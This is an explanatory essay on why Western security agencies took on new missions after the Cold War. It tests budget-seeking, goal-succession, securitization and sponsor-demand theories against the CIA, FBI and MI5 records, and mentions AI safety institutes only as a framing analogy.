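# How security agencies sought new missions after the Cold War, and what that suggests about AI safety bodies

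## What did security agencies lose when the Cold War ended?

Western governments built large permanent security organisations for the Cold War, the political and military contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, that ran from the late 1940s to 1991. The Soviet side collapsed between 1989 and 1991, but the Western organisations remained. Over the following decade they took on or expanded work against drug trafficking, terrorism, organised crime, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the theft of trade secrets. NATO, the Western military alliance, also began to fight outside the territory its members had promised to defend. A familiar explanation is that these organisations needed new enemies to keep their budgets. Whether that is right matters for any public body created to deal with a single danger, including the institutes that several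 governments have opened since 2023 to test AI systems.

An organisation's *founding threat* is the danger that it exists to meet, or that brings in most of its money. For Western security agencies in 1989, this was the Soviet Union and the communist states of Eastern Europe.

### From the Berlin Wall to the end of the Soviet Union

The retreat began before the Wall opened. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations that he would cut his ground forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe within two years. The main dates after that come from the chronology in the CIA's *At Cold War’s End*, a 1999 volume of declassified assessments:

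- 9 November 1989: the Berlin Wall opens. By the end of December communist rule has collapsed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Romania.
- 2–3 December 1989: Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush meet at Malta.
- 3 October 1990: East and West Germany unite, and the united country belongs to NATO.
- 19 November 1990: the two alliances sign a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It sets equal ceilings, so the Soviet side has to destroy far more weapons.
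- 25 February 1991: the members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, cancel their military agreements.
- 18–21 August 1991: Soviet hardliners attempt a coup against Gorbachev and fail.
- 11 October 1991: the Soviet authorities break up the KGB, their main security and spy service, into five organisations.
- 25 December 1991: Gorbachev resigns. Six days later the Soviet Union ceases to exist in international law.

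The CIA's chronology dates the formal end of the Warsaw Pact to 31 March 1991, while NATO gives 1 July, when the Czechoslovak president, Vaclav Havel, declared it over. The difference matters little because the military agreements had already ended in February.

The Cold War ended so quickly that security agencies, which train linguists and order satellites years ahead, had almost no time to plan for the loss of their main subject. The CIA historian Benjamin Fischer noted that some events, including Soviet consent to a united Germany inside NATO, happened too fast to appear in any of the American intelligence estimates.

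### How much of their work pointed at Moscow

The CIA studied Soviet forces, leaders and industry, and in the 1980s it ran secret military operations against the Soviet Union or its proxies in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. Inside the United States, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) hunted Soviet-bloc spies. The Pentagon, the US defence department, kept forces ready for a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, where NATO faced the Warsaw Pact. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, worked against espionage and subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the state from within. West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, spied chiefly on East Germany and the Soviet Union, often badly. According to Deutsche Welle's *Germany’s Foreign Intelligence Agency Turns 50*, up to 90 percent of its informants in East Germany also worked for the Stasi, the East German secret police.

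*C.I.A. Casting About for New Missions* (Sciolino, 1992), a New York Times article, gives a rough measure of how much American intelligence had depended on the Soviet threat. It reported that few if any CIA officials still thought the intelligence agencies needed to focus 60 percent of their resources on that threat. The budgets were secret, so the figure is a journalist's and unaudited, but it is consistent with the staff cuts. In two years the CIA had cut the number of people working on Soviet foreign policy by two-thirds and its weapons analysts by a quarter. It had also closed its Soviet disinformation unit, and KGB officers were touring its headquarters as visitors. Thousands of specialists across the agencies knew how to intercept Soviet military communications, but the intelligence writer Jeffrey Richelson doubted that the listening posts in Germany were still needed "when there's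 nothing more to listen to".

The losses went on for years. *‘The System was Blinking Red’* (2020), a chapter in an academic history of the CIA, quotes George Tenet, who became the agency's director in 1997, as saying that it lost "nearly one in four" of its positions. He also said that recruiting had nearly stopped by the mid-1990s.

In a report quoted in the historian Christopher Andrew's *Since the Cold War*, MI5 told Britain's Home Secretary that between 1989 and 1991 subversion had reached a new low and that spying by some countries, though not Russia, had "all but disappeared". In the United States, Sciolino reported, spying by East European services had virtually disappeared, but Wayne Gilbert, the FBI's intelligence chief, had detected no marked drop in Russian spying. The Soviet nuclear weapons also remained, and in May 1993 the top priority of American intelligence was to track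 who controlled them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA Finds That End of Cold War Means Doing More With Less*. The founding threat had shrunk a great deal but not vanished, so an agency could honestly defend some of its old work.

An organisation's *mission* is what it spends its people and money on in practice, and its *mandate* is what law, treaty or executive order permits or requires it to do. MI5's mission changed quickly. Stella Rimington (1994), then head of the service, said in *Intelligence, security and the law* that over four years its counter-espionage resources had halved while the share of effort on counter-terrorism had doubled. MI5's mandate was wider than either task, since the Security Service Act made protecting national security its main function. A mandate that broad lets an agency change its mission without a vote in parliament.

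### A senator who wanted to close the CIA, and a general short of enemies

The bluntest response came from Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York who had once sat on the Senate's intelligence committee. On 19 May 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, Moynihan (1991) argued in *Do We Still Need the C.I.A.?* that the agency was no longer needed and the State Department could do its work. His End of the Cold War Act of 1991, then before the Senate, would have put the Secretary of State in charge of that work. In January 1995 he tried again with the *Abolition of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1995*, which would have required the Secretary of State to draw up a transfer plan within a year and take over all the CIA's functions within two. Neither bill became law.

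The end of the Cold War gave an opening to critics whose doubts about the CIA were older. Moynihan based his case partly on the Soviet collapse, but also on his view that the CIA had been wrong about the big political and economic questions for a quarter of a century. McGarr (2015), in *‘Do we still need the CIA?’*, traces Moynihan's doubts to the early 1970s, when he was ambassador to India. The idea of putting the State Department in charge was older still. Dean Acheson, a future Secretary of State, warned the president in 1947 that nobody would be able to control the new agency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounted.

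Moynihan called the CIA's work on its new subjects "organizational maintenance", meaning that its real purpose was to keep the organisation going. John Helgerson, who ran the CIA's analysis, disagreed. "If ever there was a non-problem, this is it," he told Sciolino of the search for a mission, adding that the agency could put its entire staff on drugs and weapons proliferation without solving either. Both men had a stake in the answer, but others could check Helgerson's claim that policymakers were already asking for more than his analysts could supply.

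General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's senior military officer, told the Army Times in an interview published on 8 April 1991, "I'm running out of demons. I'm running out of villains." He said only Fidel Castro of Cuba and Kim Il Sung of North Korea were left. According to The Seattle Times' *Powell* (1991), he was arguing that the victory over Iraq had made it safer to cut the military budget, although the quotation alone could suggest that he wanted a new enemy. He supported the administration's plan to cut the budget by 3 percent in each of the next five years.

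Powell said that after the cuts the country would still have 1.5 million people in uniform and 12 army divisions, though some analysts in Congress and elsewhere thought his own reasoning supported deeper cuts. That autumn, in The Christian Science Monitor's *The World Through Colin Powell's Eyes*, an interviewer asked him why the United States still needed more than a million troops. He replied that on the first morning of the August coup he received faxes complaining that he had cut too fast, and that days later, after the coup had failed, others asked why he was not cutting more. Powell thus conceded that the main enemy was gone and accepted smaller forces, but defended keeping a large force as insurance. His remark about demons is good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders knew they had trouble justifying its forces, but not that the Pentagon invented threats.

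These arguments appealed to the *peace dividend*, the public money that people expected lower security spending to free. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, called in a television commercial for a 50 percent cut in military spending and more money for schools, health care and the economy. Decisions about cuts lay with the *sponsor*, the legislature, executive or group of member states that funds an organisation and can change its mandate. The CIA's sponsor was Congress together with the president. In December 1991 the agency's new director, Robert Gates, warned intelligence officials that if he did not specify budget cuts, Congress would.

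### Three explanations for the new tasks

Moynihan's phrase can be turned into a testable claim: when the founding threat receded, the agencies themselves redefined what counted as a threat in order to preserve their staff, budgets and powers.

In January 1993, the Los Angeles Times article *Post-Cold War CIA Fighting for Its Future* described an agency "groping for new justifications", from narcotics to the competitiveness of American industry. CIA director Robert Gates was then giving farewell speeches against further cuts, and he had begun to stress that America's wars since 1945 had been in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, not against the Soviet Union. This was equally true when the agencies were building satellites to watch Soviet missiles.

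Two kinds of behaviour would fit the claim. One is *threat inflation*, presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Senator Dennis DeConcini, the incoming chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, accused the CIA of this, saying that its Cold War analyses of the Soviet economy had been "politically motivated" to build up American defence. The CIA's own history disputes this and says that the analysts reported Soviet stagnation and decline in good time. The other is *mission creep*, the gradual growth of an organisation's tasks beyond those it was set up to do. In 1991 the FBI adopted a new National Security Threat List, which widened its counterintelligence work from hostile spy services to any country that posed a serious intelligence threat, and to the theft of trade secrets. Mission creep need not be secret, and in this case the Attorney General approved the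 list.

A rival explanation is that the new threats were real. James Woolsey, who succeeded Gates, told Congress in 1993 that the Soviet collapse had revealed a world "in some ways more dangerous" than before. His statement proves little by itself, because his budget was under attack. The rise in Provisional IRA attacks that MI5 faced is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's testimony. The group, the main Irish republican armed organisation, carried out attacks in Britain on nineteen days in 1990, more than in the whole of the 1980s according to Andrew, and on forty-seven days in 1992.

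Politicians may instead have chosen the tasks, and the agencies obeyed. In November 1991 President Bush (1991), in *National Security Review 29, Intelligence Capabilities, 1992-2005*, ordered a rethink of the role and priorities of American intelligence. He listed terrorism, narcotics, proliferation and economic intelligence as subjects that had already grown in importance, and asked whether the environment, water shortages and global health should join them. Outside pressure for one proposed task met open resistance. DeConcini saw a limited role for spying on foreign companies, but Gates said that American intelligence would not do it. The review does not settle who first proposed the new tasks, because Bush wrote that the agencies were "being asked" to cope with everything from Soviet forces to AIDS without naming who was asking.

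The FBI's first large move after the Cold War shows why it can be hard to tell whether an agency took on a task because it wanted the work, because its political superiors wanted it done, or because the work was useful, since all three can be true at once. In January 1992 the bureau moved 300 agents from foreign counterintelligence to gangs and violent crime. The Associated Press' *FBI will focus attention on gangs* (1992) called it the largest reallocation of manpower in the bureau's history. In its own account, the FBI "responded as an agency" to the changed world. Attorney General William Barr, the FBI director's superior, said in a speech that June that the changing world situation "allowed me to shift 300 FBI agents" (Justice Department, 1992). There was also a real need, since by the bureau's figures violent crime had risen 40 percent in ten years.

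That overlap is why motive alone is a bad test. Four questions get further, and each can be put to every agency in turn.

1. *Who proposed the new task?* If the agencies were protecting themselves, they should usually have asked first. If politicians imposed the work, there should be orders and laws that came before any request, and sometimes an agency that objected.
2. *Did money follow?* An agency that gained a task while its total budget fell may still have softened the fall, but it did not grow by finding an enemy. American intelligence was planning in 1993 to shed about 18 percent of its staff by 1997, new missions included.
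3. *Was the threat real?* The fair standard is the evidence that officials had at the time, because later attacks can make a weak forecast look wise. Self-interest does not answer this question, since people with budgets to defend are sometimes right.
4. *What happened to the old powers?* Files, surveillance methods and legal authorities can outlast the danger that justified them and pass to the new task. They can also lapse, as when MI5 stopped keeping a record of rank-and-file members of subversive organisations in 1992.

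## Why might an agency outlive the threat it was created to meet?

Knowing who proposed a task helps us choose between rival explanations only if they point to different people. Economists and sociologists had developed most of these explanations before 1989, from studies of government offices and charities. Four are relevant here: officials may want larger budgets, an organisation that has reached its goal may adopt another, leaders may declare a new issue a matter of survival, or politicians may find it cheaper to give a new problem to an existing organisation than to create a new one.

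### Budget-seeking

The economist Anthony Downs assumed that officials, like everyone else, act from self-interest at least part of the time. He summarised his theory in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and set it out at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He divided officials into five types. Climbers want power, income and prestige, while conservers want to keep what they have and so dislike change. The other three mix self-interest with loyalty: zealots to a narrow cause, advocates to their organisation, and statesmen to society as a whole.

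Downs argued that such people together defend and extend a "territory" of policy against rival agencies. As the organisation ages, they put less effort into doing its job well and more into keeping it going, and they widen its range of activities. Downs also thought that established bureaus rarely die, but later counts of closed agencies show that this claim is too strong. He held that officials distort what they report to their superiors, and that the distortions often add up from one level to the next. If so, small exaggerations at each level can inflate a threat even when the agency's leaders are honest.

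This theory predicts that in the 1990s, climbers and advocates in the CIA would look for work on drugs or weapons proliferation, while conservers would prefer to keep counting Soviet tanks.

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), William Niskanen, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon, replaced this mixture with a single aim. He assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest possible total budget, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. He also assumed that a bureau, unlike a shop that sells by the unit, offers its sponsor a whole programme for a whole budget, take it or leave it. It can therefore charge up to the full value that the sponsor places on the programme. He gave the US Department of Defense as a pure case. In his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, he concluded that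 most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsors.

A small example with a constant unit cost shows the mechanism. Let Q be the bureau's output, say the number of intelligence reports it produces. The sponsor values that output at aQ − bQ², where a is roughly the value of the first report and b sets how fast the value of further reports falls. Each report costs c. Two limits then apply:

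- The budget has to cover the cost. The sponsor will pay at most aQ − bQ² and the reports cost cQ, so Q cannot exceed (a − c)/b.
- The sponsor will not pay for a report that adds nothing. One more report adds about a − 2bQ, which reaches zero at Q = a/2b.

The bureau produces up to the lower limit and collects the full value as its budget. An efficient bureau would stop earlier, at Q = (a − c)/2b, where one more report is worth just what it costs. Take b = 1 and c = 40, and let the sponsor's sense of danger change a:

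| | Founding threat at full strength (a = 100) | Threat recedes (a = 60) | New mission (a = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit set by cost, (a − c)/b | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Limit set by demand, a/2b | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Output the bureau chooses | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Budget | 2,500 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Lowest cost of that output | 2,000 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Efficient output | 30 | 10 | 20 |

In a worked example of Niskanen's budget model, a receding threat cuts the sponsor's demand for an agency's services by 40 percent, from 100 to 60, and the agency's budget falls by 68 percent. A new mission that raises demand to 80 doubles the remaining budget, which is reason enough for an official to look for one. The agency overproduces throughout, by two-thirds above the efficient level at first and by a factor of two after the threat recedes. At full strength, its budget is also 500 units more than it needs, an excess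 that Niskanen called "fat" and that disappears when demand falls.

The new mission has some value even for an efficient government, since the efficient output rises from 10 to 20. The term *a* measures what the sponsor believes, so a real danger and an exaggerated one raise the budget equally. A budget that recovers after an agency takes on new work therefore does not by itself show that the agency made up the danger.

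The model also fits the timing less well than people tend to assume. Between a = 60 and a = 80, each extra point of a adds 40 to the budget, while at a = 100, one more point adds about 50. An official thus had at least as much to gain from talking up threats in 1985 as in 1992. Niskanen expected officials to spend a significant part of their time on promotion, with help from their suppliers, and thought the reward was especially high when demand was already high. The model predicts a burst of searching for new missions after 1989 only if we add the plausible assumption that officials mind losing a budget more than they enjoy gaining one.

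Later critics doubted that bureaus could bargain so well. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* pointed out that Niskanen's result requires perfect price discrimination, meaning that the bureau extracts the most its sponsor would pay for each unit. Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* modelled the bureau and the legislature as bargainers, and found that budget-hungry officials do not necessarily produce too much and that government growth depends mainly on the legislature. A Congress that could press the intelligence agencies into cuts looks more like the legislature in Miller and Moe's model than the one in Niskanen's.

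Niskanen also revised his account of what officials maximise, according to adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians*, a set of notes on his 1975 article of that name. He put more weight on the discretionary budget, which is what remains after officials cover the necessary costs. In the example, officials who cared only about this surplus would choose the efficient outputs of 30, 10 and 20, and would keep 900, 100 and 400. They would still want the new mission, but for the surplus it brings rather than the size.

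James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who had studied federal investigators, doubted that agency executives mainly want larger budgets. In *Bureaucracy* (1989) he argued that they often care at least as much about autonomy, meaning a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and little outside oversight. They may therefore turn down work that would bring conflict or blame, or that does not fit what their staff regard as the agency's real job. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of narcotics enforcement for decades, although the work would have brought him agents and money. If Wilson was right, we would expect some agencies in the 1990s to have refused tasks that politicians offered them. Robert Gates's refusal to let American intelligence spy on foreign companies fits Wilson's account better than Niskanen's.

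The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumed that officials are self-interested, but in his "bureau-shaping" theory senior officials care more about the status and quality of their own work than about the size of their organisation. They would rather advise a minister from a small office than manage a large routine operation, so when general cuts come they reshape the bureau into a small elite staff. The theory implies that intelligence chiefs would give up listening posts before they gave up the analysts who brief the president. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) also faulted the early models for assuming a woefully uninformed legislature.

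His own theory has had a mixed reception. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, interviewed senior civil servants about the British reforms that moved much government work into separate executive agencies. They judged that his bureau-shaping theory was a significant advance on budget maximisation but was flawed.

### Goal succession

An organisation can also lose its purpose by achieving it. The sociologist Peter Blau, who studied two American government agencies in the 1950s, saw staff respond by adopting new aims. He thought an organisation needed new aims to give its members incentives and to justify its existence. *Goal succession* means adopting a new purpose once the original one has been achieved or has become irrelevant. Unlike the decay that Downs described, in which procedures and posts become ends in themselves, goal succession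 can give an organisation a purpose as worthwhile as the old one.

The classic case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in January 1938 to fight polio. It relied on small gifts from tens of millions of people. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how its head, Basil O'Connor, responded when he saw success coming. In 1951, as Jonas Salk began work on a vaccine with the foundation's money, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors with a car about to become obsolete. He asked an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about what came next.

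Glasser was honestly searching for unmet need, but he also wanted work that would suit the organisation. The polling firm Gallup surveyed 2,000 Americans for him, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 leaders of local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. He wrote 28 criteria for a new programme and found 16 health problems that needed urgent attention. One criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, because such a problem suited fundraising by small gifts. The organisation's leaders dropped geriatrics partly because they thought it would bore the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little to do.

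The vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955. In July 1958 O'Connor announced a broad new programme that included arthritis, birth defects and other viral diseases. This did not stop the fall in donations, which had begun after the vaccine and lasted ten years. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent. Income rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had dropped arthritis and concentrated on birth defects, and it did not return to its 1954 peak of more than $64 million until the 1980s.

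David Sills, a sociologist, studied the foundation just before its victory. In a 1957 book he predicted that it would adjust successfully, because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose body. A decade later, in *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia entry by Banton and Sills, he reported that it was still a successful health charity. He was right that it would survive, but his prediction did not mention the lean years in between.

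If goal succession applied to security agencies in the 1990s, we would expect their staff to have started looking for new missions early, chosen tasks that suited their existing skills, and believed in those tasks. Celeste Wallander later based a theory of NATO's survival on a related distinction between general and specific assets.

A charity is a doubtful guide to how a spy agency would behave. The foundation's donors left one by one as soon as they thought polio was over. A secret service has no such donors, and its sponsor may keep funding it from habit or cut a large share of its budget in a single vote. The sample is also small, as Sills compared only four other associations. The YMCA and the American Red Cross adapted well. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against drink, and the Townsend organisation, a Depression-era campaign for old-age pensions, did not.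 Townsend's membership collapsed, and it ended up selling retail goods to maintain itself. Sills warned that such fragmentary cases could not show when organisations adapt and when they fail.

Any study of surviving organizations also leaves out those that disbanded. Banton and Sills mention two, the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which dissolved once the American Revolution had achieved their aims.

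### Securitization

*Securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that others accept extraordinary measures. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but studied how people cast an issue as a matter of life and death. They looked for this in the military, environmental, economic, societal and political fields. Identifying a case requires establishing who is speaking, what they say is at stake, and what measure outside the normal rules they want.

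In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver drew on an idea from the philosophy of language, that some statements are also acts. Saying "I promise", for example, is making a promise. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. A state official who uses the word claims a special right to do whatever is needed to stop the danger, and an issue becomes a security problem when the elite declares it one. He accepted that rulers can easily use this for their own ends, and thought it could hardly be avoided.

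Not every warning succeeds. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* quotes the 1998 book's test for a successful case: an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between the parties "by breaking free of rules". An attempt therefore fails when a speaker says that survival is at stake and asks for an exceptional measure, but the audience refuses it or deals with the matter through ordinary laws and budgets. An official who only calls drugs a serious problem and asks for more money has not made such an attempt.

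Wæver gives an example of large-scale failure. For decades, the communist governments of Eastern Europe had responded to crises by replacing the old leader with a new one, who rallied the elite by appealing for order to be restored. In 1989, nobody in the elite was willing to make that appeal.

He also claimed that Western security establishments distrusted talk of non-military threats in the 1980s, because it raised the question of why so much money went to the armed forces. After 1989, he argued, they embraced it to stay relevant and to provide jobs for strategic analysts. His evidence includes a late 1989 special issue of *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which covered the economy, the environment, migration and drugs. The reversal is suggestive, but a journal shows what strategists were discussing, not what any agency asked for. The same reversal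 would also have happened if strategists had simply been too occupied with the Soviet danger to discuss other subjects earlier.

If securitization drove the new missions, the record should contain claims that survival was at stake, followed by looser rules. A minister or the head of an agency could make these claims, and the agency should usually welcome them, since it gains powers. Many of the decade's changes do not fit this pattern. The FBI's transfer of agents to gang cases, for instance, needed no emergency powers. Floyd notes that many scholars question whether extraordinary measures should decide what counts as securitization. Without that test, though, almost any speech about danger would qualify, and the concept could no longer be used to distinguish cases.

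A more serious limitation for this report is that the theory describes how a task gains priority but doesn't explain why anyone wanted it to. It also sets aside whether the threat was real, which anyone judging a budget request must consider.

### Demand from sponsors

The agencies may have done very little to survive. Suppose a president or a parliament has a new problem and needs people with security clearances, foreign contacts, secure buildings and legal powers. Building such an organisation takes a law and several years, but an agency whose old work has shrunk is already available. The sponsor will reuse it whenever the cost of retraining its staff, plus the loss from a poor fit, is less than the cost and delay of starting afresh.

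Even Niskanen's work lends this some support. In 1968 he complained that it was severely difficult to create new bureaus and that reformers had a passion for merging those that did similar work. He objected because this reduced competition, but it would also tend to send new tasks to existing agencies. Miller and Moe's emphasis on the legislature supports the same conclusion, although they were writing about the growth of government in general.

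Uncertainty also gives sponsors a motive to keep an agency open. Wæver observed that, after German unification, so many unexpected things had happened that people believed no institution should close, even one that seemed unnecessary. A government that half expects the old danger to return can keep the agency in case it does, and have the same staff do some work on a new problem.

What happened in the United States broadly fits the reuse explanation. In *From War Fighting to Crime Fighting*, Andreas and Price (2001) describe how the government redeployed its coercive apparatus, especially in the 1990s. Military hardware and technology came into use for policing, law enforcement and intelligence overlapped more, and the armed forces took on police operations at home and abroad. However, successful lobbying by the agencies would have produced the same changes, so the changes alone are not enough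 to tell which explanation is right.

An organisation already searching for a new mission can also receive offers. While Glasser was drawing up his criteria, several health agencies asked the polio foundation to run them, and the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation twice suggested a merger before its own chapters voted the idea down.

If sponsors drove the change, some of the agency's new tasks should suit it badly, because the sponsors who chose them did not have to carry them out. The agency might welcome the change, be indifferent to it or openly oppose it.

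It is hard to show that reusing an existing agency saves money. A linguist who spent 15 years on Soviet military signals may be expensive to retrain for work on Colombian traffickers. Politicians' demand for a new mission is also not always independent of the agency, because they learn about dangers largely from the agencies that deal with them. A president may order what his intelligence chief suggested the week before. Early drafts and private correspondence are therefore better evidence of who first proposed a mission than the date on a law.

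### What each explanation predicts

Reluctance to take on a new task is the most useful evidence of an agency's motives. An agency that resists a funded task is unlikely to be maximising its budget, although it can also feign reluctance to get more money for the job. Eagerness is weaker evidence because budget-seeking and goal succession both predict it. The choice of task distinguishes these two explanations, since officials who want money should take whatever pays, while staff who want a purpose should prefer work that suits their skills, even when it pays less.

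| Explanation | Who proposes the new task? | Does the agency welcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-seeking (Niskanen) | The agency, often with its suppliers | Yes, if money comes with it |
| Autonomy (Wilson's objection) | Either side | Only if the task fits its core work and brings few rivals or constraints |
| Bureau-shaping (Dunleavy's objection) | Senior officials, for work close to policy | Yes for high-status analysis and advice, no for large routine operations |
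| Goal succession | The agency's own leaders and staff, sometimes before the founding threat has gone | Yes, if it suits existing skills |
| Securitization | Any leader with enough authority to declare a threat to survival | Usually, because new powers come with it |
| Demand from sponsors | The legislature, the executive or the member states | Not necessarily; it may object and still have to obey |

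## What did American intelligence agencies put in the Soviet Union's place?

Robert Gates became Director of Central Intelligence in November 1991, about six weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. In that post he headed the CIA and coordinated the other American intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which manages the spy satellites. By early 1992 the chairmen of the Senate and House intelligence committees had both introduced bills to reorganise these agencies, so Gates had a few months at most to explain what they would do without their largest target.

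### The customers write a list

President Bush signed the order to rethink intelligence priorities three days after Gates was sworn in. The order was a review, which Bush used to commission a study, though Sciolino called it a directive, the term for a document in which he announced a decision.

In *National Security Review 29* (1991), President Bush told twenty senior officials, from the Secretary of State to the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, to set out the intelligence their departments would need up to 2005. Departments had to leave their own intelligence offices out of this stage, so the list came from the users of intelligence rather than its producers. Bush also asked which information they were receiving but could do without. Gates then had until 20 March 1992 to match staff and money to the answers.

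The idea for the review apparently came from Gates. At a joint hearing of the two intelligence committees on 1 April 1992, Senator Frank Murkowski, the Senate committee's vice chairman, credited Gates with having "persuaded our President" to order it (Senate Intelligence Committee, *S. 2198 and S. 421 to Reorganize the United States Intelligence Community*, 1993). So the demand came from the departments, but the head of the intelligence agencies had arranged for them to be asked.

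Gates summarised their answers at the hearing. The former Soviet republics remained the greatest concern, especially their politics, their economies and the control of their nuclear weapons. The departments put narcotics, terrorism and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the same top group. They also considered finance, trade and foreign technology of major importance, and made new requests about the environment, natural resources and health. Gates denied that the agencies were hunting for work and told the committees that the dangerous world he had described was "a reality, not a phantom". On the same day, the president's spokesman announced that Bush had approved significant shifts of money within the intelligence programme for 1993 to 1997 (Fitzwater, 1992, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Organizational Changes in the Intelligence Community*).

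Stanley Kober, an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, thought a survey of this kind was bound to produce a long list. In *The CIA as Economic Spy*, Kober (1992) argued that people do not cut back on something they get for nothing, and that Bush should have asked each department what intelligence it would pay for out of its existing budget. Kober was also suspicious of the timing, since the agencies had just lost their most important mission and the public was expecting a peace dividend.

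Bush had at least asked the departments what they could give up. But a department saved nothing by giving up a report, so it had little reason to answer carefully. Four years later, the users conceded Kober's main point in testimony to the Aspin-Brown Commission, which Congress and President Clinton had created in 1994 to review the intelligence agencies. They said they would ask for less and choose more carefully if they had to pay. In its 1996 chapter *The Cost of Intelligence*, the Commission called these customers' appetite "essentially insatiable".

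The Commission considered making departments pay for intelligence but decided against it, because nobody could say what a map or a photograph was worth. It was also unclear what an agency should do with a vital warning for a department that had already used up its allowance. These difficulties are real, but they don't answer Kober's criticism. In Niskanen's model, a bureau gains when its sponsor places a higher value on its work. The departments that used American intelligence could call almost anything valuable without paying for it, so the agencies' list of tasks could grow without anyone exaggerating a threat.

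### New centres, smaller Soviet units

The CIA had begun to change before the survey. In the summer of 1991 it cleared a wing of one of its buildings for a Non-Proliferation Center, and by February 1992 almost 100 experts worked there, Sciolino reported. The agency disbanded its Soviet insurgency branch, on top of the cuts to its Soviet foreign policy and weapons analysts. Its Office of Soviet Analysis became the Office of Slavic and Eurasian Analysis, whose director, George Kolt, warned that he could not order a specialist to study Uzbekistan one day and Latvia the next. A CIA recruiter told graduates in New Jersey that the agency was really looking for economists.

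Of the new subjects, proliferation was arguably the closest to the old work. Some 27,000 nuclear warheads remained on former Soviet soil in 1993, according to Time magazine, and officials feared that some might reach irresponsible governments or terrorists. Analysts who had spent their careers counting Soviet missiles knew a good deal about where they were and who guarded them. Officials were less certain about other countries. Gates said more than 20 were acquiring dangerous weapons or missiles, and Time reported that more than 25 were on the way to weapons of mass destruction.

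The Aspin-Brown Commission reported in its chapter *The Role of Intelligence* that drugs were the only newer cross-border subject to cause significant controversy among its witnesses. The Drug Enforcement Administration already investigated traffickers abroad. Some witnesses said that CIA officers duplicated this work when they recruited informants in the drug trade, and that the CIA risked tainting itself by dealing with criminals. The Commission wanted the CIA to continue because of its special expertise, but admitted that intelligence could do only so much about drugs in the United States.

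Environmental work required much less change. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union and much of the rest of the world since 1960, and the pictures included forests and coastlines. Scientists who reviewed the archive concluded that it could help them measure deforestation and the effects of global warming. Clinton authorised the release of the images taken from 1960 to 1972. The agencies also watched for activities like Soviet dumping of radioactive waste in the Arctic, but they did only limited environmental analysis. The Commission thought this was the right amount, because civilian agencies were usually better placed to do the analysis. It similarly considered work on world health legitimate but not worth substantial resources.

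Environmental monitoring cost little because it used satellites that the government had already bought for another purpose, and no one proposed funding the agencies on that basis. It is therefore a poor example of an agency inventing an enemy to save its budget.

The CIA kept its legal authority to run secret operations to influence events abroad, but these operations became fewer and smaller after the Cold War. Some witnesses told the Commission that the United States should give them up. Every former cabinet-level official who addressed the question wanted the president to keep the option. They now justified it by the agencies' new missions, giving examples such as disrupting a terrorist group, hampering a hostile state's weapons programme or stopping drug shipments.

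### Spying on foreign economies

*Economic espionage* is a state's spying on foreign firms or governments for commercial or economic information. American officials took very different positions on its use by the United States and its use against the United States.

In a speech to the Economic Club of Detroit on 13 April 1992, Gates said that the review had revealed a dramatic increase in the importance of economics. Kober quoted the prepared text as saying that nearly 40 percent of the *new* requirements were economic, but Lardner (1992), in *U.S. Demands for Economic Intelligence Up Sharply, Gates Says*, reported the figure as 40 percent of all the requirements the departments listed. In either case, Gates was counting requests, and a request for a paragraph on Japanese semiconductors could count the same as one for a year of satellite coverage, so the figure does not mean that 40 percent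 of the money went to economics.

According to Lardner, Gates set out three economic tasks for the agencies. They would help the government make economic policy, partly by following trade negotiations and other countries' hidden subsidies. They would watch foreign technology, such as fast computers, that could affect national security. They would also protect American firms from foreign spies. Gates ruled out stealing secrets for those firms, and quoted a CIA officer who had told him, "I'm prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company."

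Much of this work was old. *Government Spying for Commercial Gain* (Burton, 1994), an article in the CIA's own journal, called collecting economic information for government officials the "traditional" approach and traced it to a 1949 textbook. The Aspin-Brown Commission found that American intelligence had done it for close to fifty years. The pressure to go further and give secrets to companies was new.

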